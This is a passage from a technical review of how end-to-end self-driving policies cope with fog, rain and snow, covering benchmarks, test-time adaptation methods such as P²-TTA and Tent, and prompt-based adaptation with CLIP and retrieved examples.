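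Chance also affects these collision rates, because so few planned paths end in a collision. Liao and colleagues tested 5,689 frames per type of corruption, so a rise from 0.29% to 0.32% means about two more collisions, and a rise from 0.13% to 0.56% means about 24 more. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, so one difficult street can add several collisions. In the version with the small increase, the rate for three-second paths fell in fog, from 0.53% to 0.47%.

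In the tests that produced the smaller figure, simulated snow more than tripled UniAD's collision rate, so that figure doesn't show that UniAD copes with bad weather. Finding out why the figures differ would require running both fog programs on the same copy of UniAD and scoring the results in the same way.

Fog affected other policies more. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* reports that fog raised the collision rate of ST-P3, an older camera-based planner, from 1.61% to 5.38%, and that almost 11% of its three-second paths led to a collision. The rate rose from 0.18% to 0.36% for CoIRL-AD, which combines imitation with reinforcement learning, and from 0.08% to 0.12% for DiffusionDrive, which generates paths by gradually removing noise from random ones. Any single figure for the effect of fog on end-to-end driving would therefore depend mostly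 on which model was tested.

These rates need to be read cautiously, because moving to a new city can harm a policy as much as fog harmed some of the others. In further tests from the same paper, a policy called SparseDrive, trained only on drives from Boston, had a collision rate of 0.01% there but between 0.10% and 0.51% in three parts of Singapore, with no artificial weather. Traffic in Singapore drives on the left, and the streets look different.

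The team also tested this Boston-trained policy on scenes with strong interactions between road users, which make up less than 5% of the Singapore test data. The collision rate in these scenes fell from 1.15% in clear images to 0.51% in fog. This is probably because a handful of planned paths determine the result in such a small set, or because the fog happened to slow the policy in a few scenes where that helped, rather than because fog generally improves its driving.

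### Do language models make driving more robust?

Some evidence suggests that a language model's broad pretraining helps in bad weather. Liao and colleagues conclude that policies with language models withstand degraded sensor data better than those without. The table shows their collision rates, in percent.

| Policy | Language model | Clear | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | No | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
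| VAD | No | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| DriveVLM | Yes | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| OpenEMMA | Yes | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | Yes | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| RoboDriveVLM, all sensors | Yes | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

In snow, every policy with a language model did better than both policies without one. In fog, VAD beat DriveVLM and OpenEMMA and was about level with the camera-only version of RoboDriveVLM, the team's own policy. The full version of RoboDriveVLM did best, but it also used lidar and radar. The team added artificial weather to the camera images and lidar data but doesn't mention doing the same to the radar data, so part of the full version's advantage may come from clean radar data.

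Their conclusion rests partly on a relative score:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{\text{collision rate in bad weather}}{\text{collision rate in clear weather}} \times \left(1 + \frac{\text{invalid answers}}{\text{all answers}}\right)$$

The second factor penalises language models that don't answer with a usable path. The score measures how much a policy changes between clear and bad weather, so a poor policy that ignores the weather can score very well. In fog, UniAD scores 431% and OpenEMMA about 100%, where lower is better. But OpenEMMA plans as many collisions in clear weather as in fog, and its collision rate in fog is 0.57%, no better than UniAD's 0.56%.

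OpenEMMA may have made little use of the image. Along with one front-camera image, it received the car's speed and curvature for the past five seconds. Its L2 error was 1.09 metres in the lightest fog and 1.07 in the densest, whereas a policy that depended on seeing distant vehicles and lane markings should get worse as the fog thickens. DriveVLM also received the car's path over the past two seconds. The team tested its own reconstructions of both systems, which used a different underlying VLM from the originals and, for DriveVLM, less training data, so the originals could perform differently.

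Even the clear advantage in snow doesn't show that language helped, because the policies also differ in their vision networks, training data and inputs. A fair test would be to train the same vision network on the same drives with and without a language model, then compare the two versions in bad weather.

Text input gives the policy another way to fail. Liao and colleagues deleted random words from the prompt to imitate lost data. The camera-only RoboDriveVLM's collision rate rose from 0.18% to 1.10%, far more than in any simulated weather. In another test they added conversation between passengers, including the remark "This road gets really slippery when it rains. We should slow down." OpenEMMA then gave no usable path for 2,919 of the 5,689 frames. Its ordinary collision rate remained almost unchanged, at 0.55%, because that measure excludes invalid answers. When a developer adapts a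 policy through its prompt, a sensible sentence about the weather can therefore disrupt the output format as well as improve the driving.

Some tests ask models questions instead of having them plan a path. DriveBench (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) does this with artificially corrupted driving images. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that VLM-based driving systems get noticeably worse when images deteriorate. But a good answer doesn't prove that a model has recognised the scene. A model that has missed the vehicle in the next lane can still answer "Slow down and keep your distance", which suits almost any foggy picture.

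Yan and colleagues therefore divided the problem into smaller questions. They used K-Radar, a dataset of camera, lidar and radar recordings made in real weather, including fog, rain, sleet and snow. They converted the lidar and radar data into overhead images that a VLM could process. They then wrote more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about roughly 1,300 test frames. The questions cover how well a given sensor captures an object, which sensor to trust, whether the camera and overhead images show objects in the same places, which object poses a risk, and which path is safe.

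Current models did poorly at judging what each sensor could capture and at tracking positions. Many chose cautious actions but often failed to identify where the danger was and which path was safe. In the foggy lane change, this weakness could be fatal, because braking in the centre lane is cautious if the danger is ahead but increases the danger if a truck is close behind.

VLMs generated the questions, and people with doctoral-level training in computer science or engineering checked them against the sensor data and corrected mistakes. Because the weather is real, the results are more relevant than those from artificial haze. However, the clear and foggy frames don't show the same streets with the same traffic, so the test can't show how much of the difficulty came from the weather. Yan and colleagues also say that correct answers alone don't mean a model will drive well in closed loop.

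### When the policy drives

*Fail2Drive* tested in closed loop whether driving policies can handle situations outside their training. Gerstenecker and colleagues built 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. The routes in each pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a familiar scenario and the other an altered version, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian, so any difference in performance should come from the alteration. The team ran seven learned policies with three random seeds each.

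Performance dropped by 16.3% on average. This figure combines two scores, the success rate $SR$ and CARLA's driving score $DS$, which takes off points for infractions, in a harmonic mean:

$$HM = \frac{2 \cdot DS \cdot SR}{DS + SR}$$

The success rate alone fell by 22.8%. UniAD's combined score went from 41.2 to 33.9, so it was weak even in familiar scenarios.

The 16.3% can't serve as an estimate of what fog or rain would do, because none of the alterations involves weather. They are harmless distractions beside the road, unfamiliar obstacles to steer around, unfamiliar objects to brake for, and situations that call for unusual behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. The closest to weather is a stop sign with snow painted over part of it, which didn't affect three of the four strongest policies. The fourth, SimLingo, broke the stopping rule in 33% of these scenarios instead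 of 6%, but mainly because it stopped too far before the line.

Among the four strongest policies, the combined score fell by about 7% when a familiar need to brake had an unfamiliar cause, by 34% when the car had to steer around something new, and by 54% when it needed unusual behaviour. The policies tolerated many changes in appearance as long as the right response stayed the same. If fog has a similar effect, a policy might still brake for the car ahead but fail at a lane change that requires a longer wait than usual. This is a guess based on other kinds of change, and it would need to be tested in fog.

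One of the policies, PlanT 2.0, received the exact positions of all objects from the simulator, yet its score still fell by 25%, from 86.4 to 64.8. At a construction site, its score dropped from perfect to zero when the cones were removed and only the large warning sign was left, although it still received the sign's position. A policy can therefore drive into a visible obstacle because it has learned to react to the cones. This limits how much a better sensor or a fog-removal filter could help.

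The scenarios were solvable, since a hand-written driving program with the same exact information lost only 1.7%. But the team had extended that program specifically to handle these scenarios, so comparing it with the learned policies isn't fair.

Language models gave no consistent protection here either. SimLingo, which builds on a VLM, had the best score of the sensor-based policies in familiar scenarios, but lost 23.1% in unfamiliar ones, compared with 16.5% for TransFuser++. Orion, which also contains a language model, lost only 7.7%, but it started much lower, at 52.5. When a group of pedestrians walked along the road, SimLingo hit them in 87% of cases. Its descriptions often gave a plausible reason to slow down, but the reason was a car or cyclist that didn't exist, which it planned to follow.

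*Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* comes closer to measuring how bad images affect closed-loop driving. The team ran five policies on ten routes in CARLA, first with normal camera images and then with heavy random noise in every pixel. Without adaptation, all five policies collided on more routes when the images were noisy.

| Policy | Routes with a collision, normal images | Routes with a collision, noisy images |
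|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| TransFuser++ | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| DriveTransformer | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| TCP | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

These collision rates can't be compared directly with the much lower open-loop ones, where even heavy noise leads to a collision on only 0.95% of UniAD's planned paths. A closed-loop drive involves many decisions, and a single crash is enough to count the whole route as a collision. With only ten routes, one unlucky crash also shifts the rate by ten percentage points. Still, the routes were the same with and without noise, so the damaged images are the most likely cause of the large increases for SparseDriveV2 and TransFuser++. SimLingo had the fewest collisions under noise, which is some evidence in favour of language models, though its design also differs from the others in ways unrelated to language.

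Random noise is a poor substitute for fog because it damages the image of a car five metres away as much as that of a car 50 metres away. It also leaves the road dry. A policy that crashes in noise on a quiet street might drive safely there in fog, where nearby objects remain visible. At the highway junction, a policy that drives safely in noise might crash in fog, because the vehicle that matters is still far away when the policy has to decide.

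## Changing the model's weights: training for bad weather and test-time updates

Khurram and colleagues want to adapt a driving policy through its prompt because they consider retraining for every new condition impractical. The strength of that reason depends on how many resources retraining takes and how well it works. Test-time adaptation, which changes a few weights while the car drives, is another alternative to prompting.

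### Training before the drive

The most direct way to improve a policy's driving in fog is to train it on recordings of people driving in fog. Imitation learning needs no annotators, because the driver's steering and braking serve as the labels. The recordings also show drivers slowing down and leaving longer gaps, so the policy learns something about grip as well as visibility.

The hard part is collecting enough data in bad weather. Mario Bijelic and colleagues recorded more than 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe for *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2020), and still found too little extreme weather to train on. Lane changes in fog are rarer still. If one hour of driving in a hundred is foggy, and a driver makes one lane change in each foggy hour, a fleet has to drive about 100 hours for each example.

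Alternatively, a program can add fog to clear recordings by applying the fog formula for $I(d)$, if the distance at every pixel is available. Some image processing then gives the developer as much foggy footage as there is clear footage. But the labels still come from clear weather, so if the driver held 50 km/h, the policy learns to hold 50 km/h in fog. A simulator avoids this only if its expert drives differently in fog. Fog doesn't affect an expert program that reads the exact positions of all vehicles, so it will slow down only if its programmers make it.

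Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a network on labelled clear images and real, unlabelled foggy ones, usually so that both produce similar features. In the adversarial version, a second network learns to classify images as clear or foggy from these features, while the first learns to produce features that the second misclassifies. The developer needs foggy footage and another round of training, but the footage doesn't have to show good driving.

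Shai Ben-David and colleagues showed in 2010 why this can work and where it stops working. For a classifier $h$ that sorts inputs into two classes,

$$\epsilon_{\text{fog}}(h) \le \epsilon_{\text{clear}}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d + \lambda$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error rate in each condition, and $d$ measures how well classifiers of this kind can distinguish clear features from foggy ones. $\lambda$ is the lowest total error that one such classifier can reach across both conditions. Domain adaptation lowers the first two terms, but it can raise $\lambda$. Suppose the right speed is 50 km/h in clear air and 30 in fog. If adaptation removes the signs of fog from the features, a planner that relies on them can't get both speeds right. The bound covers single decisions, not whole drives, but the same problem applies to a driving policy.

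Reinforcement learning in a simulator can teach a policy to slow down without an expert, because the reward depends on what happens to the car. The developer can vary the weather between practice drives and train one policy on all of it. The main drawback is the amount of practice required. Delavari and colleagues reviewed roughly 100 CARLA studies and found that more than 80% use model-free methods, which learn from experience without a model of how the world responds and often need large amounts of training data. At ten decisions per second, a million decisions take about 28 hours of simulated driving.

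Meta-reinforcement learning looks for weights that a short round of extra training can adapt to new weather. In one common form, training minimises

$$\sum_k L_k\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla L_k(\theta)\big)$$

where $L_k$ is the loss in weather $k$, $\theta$ are the weights and $\alpha$ is the size of the update. The formula scores the weights after one update in each kind of weather, so every training step needs practice drives both before and after that update. In use, the car also needs some driving with rewards in the new weather. Delavari and colleagues list meta-learning as a direction for future research, and they count the transfer from simulation to real roads among the unsolved problems.

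### Training for different physics

Poor grip lengthens braking distances even if foggy images are made to look clear. A policy could learn to allow for it if it received a measure of grip as an input, and *MVAdapt* (Oh and Park, 2026) comes close to testing this by varying the vehicle. It took a version of TransFuser++ trained to drive one car in CARLA and used it to drive 27 others. The driving score, which is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions, fell from 80.3 out of 100 on the original car to an average of 19.3 on the other vehicles.

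They then froze the part of the network that processes camera and lidar data, and trained a small module to combine that part's output with the vehicle's properties, such as mass, size, wheel radius and engine torque. They trained the module on about a million frames from those 27 vehicles. The average score rose to 78.2 on the training vehicles, and from 28.8 to 63.0 on 31 vehicles that were not in the training data. In a separate test, simply attaching the properties to the other inputs raised the score only from 25.4 to 32.1, while the full module reached 82.5.

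The module still drove a heavy truck poorly. It finished every route but committed many infractions, and scored 30.4. After further training on about 37,000 frames of truck driving, around 3% of the original amount, it scored 61.9.

A policy given its car's handling properties can therefore drive much better, at least in simulation. But those properties don't include tyre friction, and Oh and Park didn't vary the weather. The car also has to estimate a wet road's friction while driving on it, whereas a developer can look up a truck's mass in advance.

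### Is retraining impractical?

Training research models takes a modest amount of computing. Lin and colleagues trained two additional networks for existing driving policies in about six hours on a server with four graphics cards, starting from 290 20-second scenes, about an hour and a half of driving. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned their VLM on eight cards, in two passes over the data. A commercial system is larger and needs far more testing before release, but a company retrains it once and installs the result in every car.

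A better objection to training for bad weather is that developers may lack the data. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* calls domain adaptation impractical when nobody knows the test conditions in advance. This is plausible for a sandstorm in a city that has never had one, though the paper doesn't test it. But developers know to expect ordinary rain and fog, and can start collecting data on them years ahead. Retraining also can't help a car that is already in unfamiliar weather, because the updated software arrives too late.

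The claim is therefore too broad. A prompt method for rain should have to outperform a policy trained in rain, since outperforming one trained only in sunshine would show little about whether retraining is worth the money. A prompt could have a real advantage in conditions that nobody recorded, or when conditions change within a single drive. Its main competitor in those cases is test-time adaptation.

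### Learning from confidence: Tent and Centaur

Tent, which Dequan Wang, Evan Shelhamer and colleagues introduced in 2020, adapts image classifiers without labels. It changes only the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a steady range. Such a layer computes

$$y = w\,\frac{x - \mu}{s} + b$$

Here $x$ is a feature, $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and spread of such features, and $w$ and $b$ are weights the network learned in training. This formula can stretch and shift features back after fog has changed them. Tent takes $\mu$ and $s$ from the new images and adjusts $w$ and $b$ to make the network's predictions more confident.

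It measures confidence by entropy. For an object with a confidence score $q$, the entropy is

$$H(q) = -q \ln q - (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

which is highest at $q = 0.5$ and zero when the network is certain either way. In the example of the vehicle in the left lane, fog lowered the score from 0.88 to 0.27, so the entropy rose from 0.37 to 0.58. Tent changes $w$ and $b$ in the direction that lowers the entropy.

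Unfortunately, there are two ways to become more certain about this vehicle. If $z$ is the network's evidence for the object, as before, then

$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,q\,(1-q)$$

An update can lower the entropy only by pushing $z$ further from zero. The fog has already made $z$ negative, so the update makes the network more confident that the lane is empty. Tent can still help because all objects share the same $w$ and $b$. If most objects in the image are nearby cars that the network recognises fairly well, the update mainly strengthens the features that mark cars, which may also raise the distant car's score. If most of the scene has faded, the update may make detection worse.

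Minimizing entropy alone helped UniAD little. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning*, applying Tent to UniAD's perception under heavy image noise recovered 2.3% of the accuracy that the planned paths had lost and removed 1.5% of the collisions that the noise had added. EATA, a later method that skips unreliable samples, removed 16.7% of the added collisions.

Centaur, by Chonghao Sima, Kashyap Chitta and colleagues (2025), applies the idea to the planned path. A planner often scores many candidate paths, and its probabilities can be spread across them even when it strongly favors one direction. If ten almost identical paths straight ahead have 9% each and ten paths to the left have 1% each, the total probability of going straight is 90%. Centaur groups the paths by direction, computes the entropy over the groups and updates the network to reduce it. The training signal therefore concerns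 a driving decision rather than an object label. But it still rewards confidence, and a planner that has failed to detect a vehicle in the left lane may assign a high probability to moving there.

### How P²-TTA works

*Coordinating Perception and Planning* introduces P²-TTA, which adds a check against the car's actual movement. The method runs the following steps on every frame.

It begins with the average entropy of the perception outputs, $L_{\text{ent}}$. For UniAD, these are the scores for ten kinds of object.

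Next, the method takes the input from the previous frame and has the model plan from it again. The plan includes a position for the present moment, $\hat{p}(\theta)$, which depends on the current weights $\theta$. The car's actual position now is $p_{\text{obs}}$, and the squared distance between them is a second loss:

$$L_{\text{motion}}(\theta) = \lVert \hat{p}(\theta) - p_{\text{obs}} \rVert^2$$

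If the old plan put the car 6.9 metres ahead but the car moved only 6.4 metres, the motion loss is 0.25. The method adds the two losses with equal weight and computes one update of $w$ and $b$ in selected normalisation layers. CoIRL-AD has no trained perception output with probabilities, so the method uses only the motion loss for that policy.

Then it limits the change. It keeps a running average of past weights, $\theta^*$, and doesn't let any weight move more than 0.005 from this average. The optimiser's first step would be about 0.01, so the limit cuts it in half. Once the method has settled on new weights $\theta$, the average follows:

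$$\theta^*_{\text{new}} = 0.8\,\theta^*_{\text{old}} + 0.2\,\theta$$

Finally, the method plans from the previous frame again with the limited update applied. If the motion loss hasn't fallen, it restores the old weights.

The limit prevents sudden jumps but not slow drift, because the average moves with the weights. If every update pushed a weight in the same direction, the average could move by 0.001 per frame. The nuScenes recordings last about 20 seconds and have two labelled frames per second, so a weight could move by about 0.04 in one recording. In an hour at the same rate, it could move by more than 7, far more than the typical scaling weight in such layers, which is around 1. The team reset the weights at the start of every recording, so the nuScenes tests don't show whether the method stays stable on a long foggy drive.

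The method takes little compute. The paper reports that it updates 0.11% of a policy's weights on average, but the paper's own counts give an average of about 0.011% over six policies. For UniAD, the method updates 30,208 of 131.82 million weights, or 0.023%. An update takes 19.9 milliseconds per frame on average and 47 for UniAD, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 and 66 centimetres respectively. The team measured these times on a data-centre graphics card, so a car's computer may need longer.

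### What it recovers in fog

The team measures success by how much of the damage the adaptation undoes:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{score in fog} - \text{score after adaptation}}{\text{score in fog} - \text{score in clear weather}}$$

In the strongest simulated fog, the mean recovery over six policies was 57.6% for the L2 error and 23.3% for the collision rate, though most of the changes were small in absolute terms.

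| Policy | L2 error in fog, before and after | Recovery | Collision rate in fog, before and after | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 5.77 m → 3.78 m | 79.9% | 5.38% → 3.15% | 59.2% |
| UniAD | 1.03 m → 1.00 m | 33.3% | 0.32% → 0.31% | 33.3% |
| DistillDrive | 0.63 m → 0.61 m | 40.0% | 0.12% → 0.11% | 20.0% |
| SparseDrive | 0.63 m → 0.62 m | 21.1% | 0.12% → 0.11% | 25.0% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.62 m → 0.58 m | 80.0% | 0.12% → 0.12% | 0.0% |
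| CoIRL-AD | 0.64 m → 0.63 m | 91.1% | 0.36% → 0.35% | 2.4% |

ST-P3, the oldest and weakest of these policies, improved a lot. For the other five, the collision rate fell by about 0.01 percentage points or not at all. That is less than one planned path in a test set of about 6,000 frames. The fog had hardly harmed these five, so there was little room for improvement, and the tests can't show how well the method would work in fog that seriously harms their driving.

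Snow did more damage, so it gives better evidence. The mean recovery in snow was 26.0% for the L2 error and 19.9% for collisions. UniAD's collision rate fell from 0.97% to 0.84%, a drop of about eight planned paths. The adaptation also did no harm on clear images, where the average L2 error fell by 1.9% and the collision rate by 3.4% across five policies. A car could therefore leave the method on without first detecting fog.

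Test-time adaptation takes a few frames to work. In tests with heavy image noise, UniAD showed no improvement in the first five frames, recovered about 17% of its lost L2 accuracy in the next five, and reached 27% towards the end of the recording. At two frames per second, a car entering a fog bank would get no benefit for about two and a half seconds.

The team also tried each part of the method separately on UniAD with noisy images. The limit on weight changes and the rejection of bad updates were active in all three tests.

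| Training signal | L2 error recovered | Added collisions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy only | 1.4% | 18.9% |
| Motion check only | 20.2% | −6.3% |
| Both | 29.5% | 34.8% |

With the motion check alone, the planned paths came closer to the recorded drive, but their rate of collision with other road users rose from 0.95% to 0.99%. This increase is small enough to be chance, but it is consistent with the motion check's loss, which has no term for other vehicles. A path can move closer to the human driver's on average and still clip a parked car that the driver narrowly passed.

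### Whose motion does the car learn from?

On recordings, the observed motion is a human driver's. If the driver brakes for a truck in the fog, the car's position half a second later reflects the braking, even if the policy never detected the truck. The method uses no future positions, but its motion check repeatedly pulls the policy's plans toward those of someone who drove well in this weather. The L2 error then measures how well the policy predicts the same driver's next few seconds, so part of the improvement in L2 is to be expected.

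When the policy drives, there is no expert. The car is where the policy's own plan took it, apart from a small error $e$ in following the plan:

$$p_{\text{obs}} = \hat{p}(\theta_{\text{old}}) + e$$

The motion loss for the old weights is therefore just $\lVert e \rVert^2$. If the car followed its plan exactly, this loss is zero, however bad the plan was. No update can lower it, so the method rejects every update, including those the entropy loss would have produced. For example, a policy that drives smoothly toward a truck it hasn't detected has zero motion loss until it crashes.

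Real cars don't follow plans exactly, so some updates would occur, and on a slippery road these could be wrong. Suppose the policy plans to brake and move only five metres in the next half second, but the car slides six. The motion check would push future plans in this situation toward six metres. That is a more accurate prediction, but the controller also treats the plan as an instruction, so it would brake less. This follows from the formula, but the paper doesn't test it on a slippery road.

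The team ran the method in closed loop on the same ten noisy CARLA routes, which come from the Bench2Drive benchmark. The table gives the driving score and the number of routes with a collision.

| Policy | Collisions, noisy images | Collisions after adaptation | Driving score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 68.6 → 74.2 |
| TransFuser++ | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 50.0 → 59.3 |
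| TCP | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 52.1 → 56.0 |
| DriveTransformer | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 38.7 → 43.7 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 40.6 → 45.3 |

Every policy scored higher after adaptation, so the method evidently helps even without a human driver's motion to learn from. Across all five policies, 33 of 50 routes had a collision before adaptation and 28 did after, compared with 18 for normal images. TransFuser++ accounted for three of the five avoided collisions.

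These results should be treated with caution. Where the team tried several configurations, it reported the one with the highest driving score after adaptation, which makes the method look better than a configuration chosen in advance would. With only ten routes, chance can also affect the scores considerably. TCP, for example, scored higher with noise and adaptation than with normal images. The team also didn't test the entropy loss and the motion check separately in closed loop, so the improvement may come entirely from the entropy loss. Finding out would require repeating the runs without the motion check and counting how many updates the method accepts.

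Results on NAVSIM, an intermediate test, support a cautious reading. The method makes one update from recorded observations, and a simulator then follows the new plan while the other traffic doesn't react. Seven policies recovered an average of 9.3% of their lost score, again with noisy images. That is much less than on nuScenes, but the two tests use different scores, and NAVSIM allows only one update.

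The motion check also depends on an accurate estimate of the car's position and heading. The team tested UniAD with motion blur and with errors added to both estimates. The method still recovered 57.5% of the lost L2 accuracy when the errors were typically one metre and two degrees, but only 3.9% when they were two metres and five degrees.

### Letting one sensor teach the others

Liao and colleagues use the car's different sensors as a source of labels. Their model can plan a path from the cameras alone, from the lidar alone or from all sensors together. It writes the path as text, one small piece at a time, and gives a probability for each piece. The method multiplies these probabilities and picks the path with the highest product:

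$$S^* = \arg\max_{S} \prod_{i} P(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

It then trains the model to produce this path from the other inputs. If fog has degraded the camera images but the lidar still works, the model can be trained on the lidar's path to make better use of those images.

In simulated fog, the collision rate fell from 0.17% to 0.14%, the same as in clear weather, but the L2 error rose slightly, from 0.41 to 0.44 metres. The drop in collisions amounts to about two of 5,689 planned paths. The drop was similar in rain and snow, and somewhat larger in darkness, from 0.25% to 0.19%. The method had a much bigger effect on a problem unrelated to weather. When an attacker tampered with the prompt, the number of unusable answers fell from 2,916 to 32.

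Like Tent, the method uses confidence as a sign of correctness. Liao and colleagues themselves argue that Tent is poorly suited to language models because they are already confident and their confidence depends on answer length. The product of probabilities has the same weakness, though the paths it compares are probably similar in length. Dense fog also degrades the cameras and lidar at the same time, so the most confident sensor may be no better than the others.

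Although the method is called test-time adaptation, the team updated the model before the evaluation began, using 32 samples picked at random from the test data. A car on the road would first have to collect such samples in the new weather, then either stop or keep driving with the old weights while the update runs.

### Practising in a simulator and choosing between plans

In Model-Based Policy Adaptation, Lin and colleagues leave the original policy's weights unchanged and train two new networks to improve its plans. All the learning happens before the drive, so the car needs no training signal on the road.

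The training data comes from the rebuilt nuScenes streets. A program takes UniAD's plan, turns it to one side, stretches or shortens it, adds noise and lets the simulated car follow the result. The program records the simulated camera images and a reward based on progress, distance from the route, collisions and speeding. The data therefore includes examples of the car leaving the recorded path, which the original recordings lack.

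One of the new networks, the adapter, learns to suggest corrections to UniAD's plan. The other, the value model, learns to estimate the total reward that a plan will earn over the next five steps, or 1.25 seconds:

$$Q = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count slightly less. As the car drives, the adapter generates 20 corrected plans, and the car follows the one with the highest $Q$.

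UniAD's closed-loop score rose from 19.4 to 66.4 out of 100 in scenes that had also supplied training data. In 70 scenes from another city, it rose from 22.2 to 60.9, so the networks hadn't merely memorised the streets. In ten scenes where another vehicle behaved dangerously, it rose from 4.5 to 70.4.

Most of this improvement came from completing more of the route. In the other city, UniAD's average route completion rose from 39% to 94%, while its score for avoiding collisions rose from 57 to 70. The overall score there was also 60.9 without the adapter, so choosing well between plans mattered more than the adapter's corrections. When the team removed the collision part of the value model, the score barely changed in these ordinary scenes but fell to 39.2 in the dangerous ones.

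These results will be hard to match for any method meant to make driving safer without retraining, but they come from unaltered scenes and don't directly measure performance in fog. The value model scores plans using camera images, so fog could cause errors in its scores, just as it causes errors in the policy's plans. The training also covers only small departures from the recorded path, because the rebuilt images lose realism beyond about 0.6 metres to the side, much less than the width of a lane. In the foggy lane change, the vehicle behind would reach the car after 3.6 seconds, but the value model only takes the first 1.25 seconds into account.

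## Adapting by prompt: descriptions, examples and retrieved memories

Adapting by description needs no foggy images, unlike retraining and test-time adaptation. Researchers first used descriptions to help models recognise what is in an image, and later put descriptions and examples into the prompts of models that make driving decisions.

### Shifting image features towards a phrase

*PØDA* (Fahes, Vu and colleagues, 2022) adapted a segmentation model, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or person, using labelled images from clear days and a phrase for each new condition, such as "driving under rain". It connected the images to the phrases with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images. CLIP turns an image or a text into a vector (a list of numbers), and the vectors of matching images and texts are close together.

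The method has two stages. In the first, it takes the early features $f$ of a clear image, which come in 256 channels, and rescales each channel:

$$f' = a\,\frac{f - m}{s} + b$$

Here $m$ and $s$ are the channel's mean and spread in that image. The method starts with $a = s$ and $b = m$, which changes nothing. The rest of CLIP's image network then turns $f'$ into a vector $v$, and the method adjusts $a$ and $b$ to reduce its distance from the phrase's vector $t$:

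$$L(a, b) = 1 - \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v \rVert\,\lVert t \rVert}$$

This loss is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. The method computes and stores a pair of $a$ and $b$ for each of the 2,975 training images. At 0.3 seconds per image, that takes about 15 minutes.

In the second stage, PØDA trains the segmentation head, which assigns the classes, for 2,000 steps on shifted features. The old labels still apply because the shift changes how the scene looks but not where the objects are. PØDA therefore changes the model's weights before the model is put into use. Khurram and colleagues write that their own method, like other prompt-driven ones, needs no parameter updates, but PØDA does need them.

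The team scored the model by dividing the overlap between each class's predicted and true areas by their combined area, then averaging over the classes. The model scored 66.8 out of 100 in clear weather. The table compares PØDA with two controls. One uses phrases unrelated to driving, such as "playful dolphins in the ocean", and the other trains on randomly shifted features without any text.

| Condition | No adaptation | Six relevant phrases, average | Six irrelevant phrases, average | Random shifts, no text |
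|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 18.3 | 24.8 | 20.5 | 21.1 |
| Snow | 39.3 | 43.9 | 40.0 | 42.8 |
| Rain | 38.2 | 41.8 | 39.3 | 42.4 |

The description clearly helped at night. In rain, random shifts worked at least as well, so most of PØDA's gain there could come from training on more varied features. Combining random shifts with the phrase for rain raised the score slightly further, to 43.2. All of these scores are far below 66.8, though part of the gap may be because the test images show different streets.

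The original paper tested PØDA in fog only on object detection. With one detector, it scored 47.3 on street images with computer-generated fog, compared with 46.3 for the best competing method. With another, it gained 1.5 points over no adaptation. The method has a weakness in fog because it applies the same $a$ and $b$ to the whole image, regardless of how far away the objects are.

Later work kept the idea but relied less on a fixed phrase. Fahes, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Adaptation with a Single Vision-Language Embedding*, found that the phrase works better if it mentions driving as well as the weather. Their method can also learn a substitute for the word "driving" from clear images, or use a single photograph when a condition is hard to describe. *Unified Language-driven Zero-shot Domain Adaptation* (2024) extends PØDA so one model can handle several conditions.

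Kim, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *SIDA*, object that one phrase can't cover the range of real weather, since one snowy street may look almost rainy and another completely white. They generate three images of each condition, compute feature shifts from them, and apply the shifts at different strengths to different parts of a training image. The strengths are random, so they still don't increase with distance as fog's effect does. *Zero Shot Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation by Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) edits the training images with instructions such as "Make it foggy". Training on the edited images raised the segmentation score by 4.3 points in fog and 9.2 in rain.

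Text can also supplement real pictures of bad weather. *CoPT* (2025) combines text with unlabelled images of the new conditions. It beats a strong competitor by 3.6 points in fog and performs about the same as that competitor in other conditions. The paper's explanation is that fog changes the look of everything fairly evenly, whereas lights at night brighten some parts of an object and hide others.

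All of these methods help a model recognise the scene, which is only part of driving in fog.

### Giving a driver examples

A prompt for driving decisions can include earlier situations and what a good driver did in each. Yingzi Ma and colleagues fine-tuned *Dolphins* (2023), a VLM, on driving videos, and it can then learn a related task from a few examples in its prompt. The driving examples come from recordings of human drivers, with explanations written by people.

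*RAG-Driver* (2024), by Jianhao Yuan and colleagues, chooses the examples automatically. It turns the current video and the car's recent motion into a vector and searches a store of human drives for the closest matches. It copies these into the prompt with their explanations and control signals. The model then explains the current scene and predicts speed and direction. The team also tested it on London recordings that were not in its training data.

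*DiLu* (2023), by Licheng Wen and colleagues, collects most of its examples itself. People start its memory by writing out the correct reasoning for a few situations. A language model drives in a simple highway simulator, and before each decision the system retrieves similar cases from memory. After a safe drive, the system can store the decisions as new cases. After a crash, the language model looks for the mistake and writes a corrected version, which the system also stores. DiLu handled changes in the number of lanes or the traffic density better than a reinforcement learning policy did.

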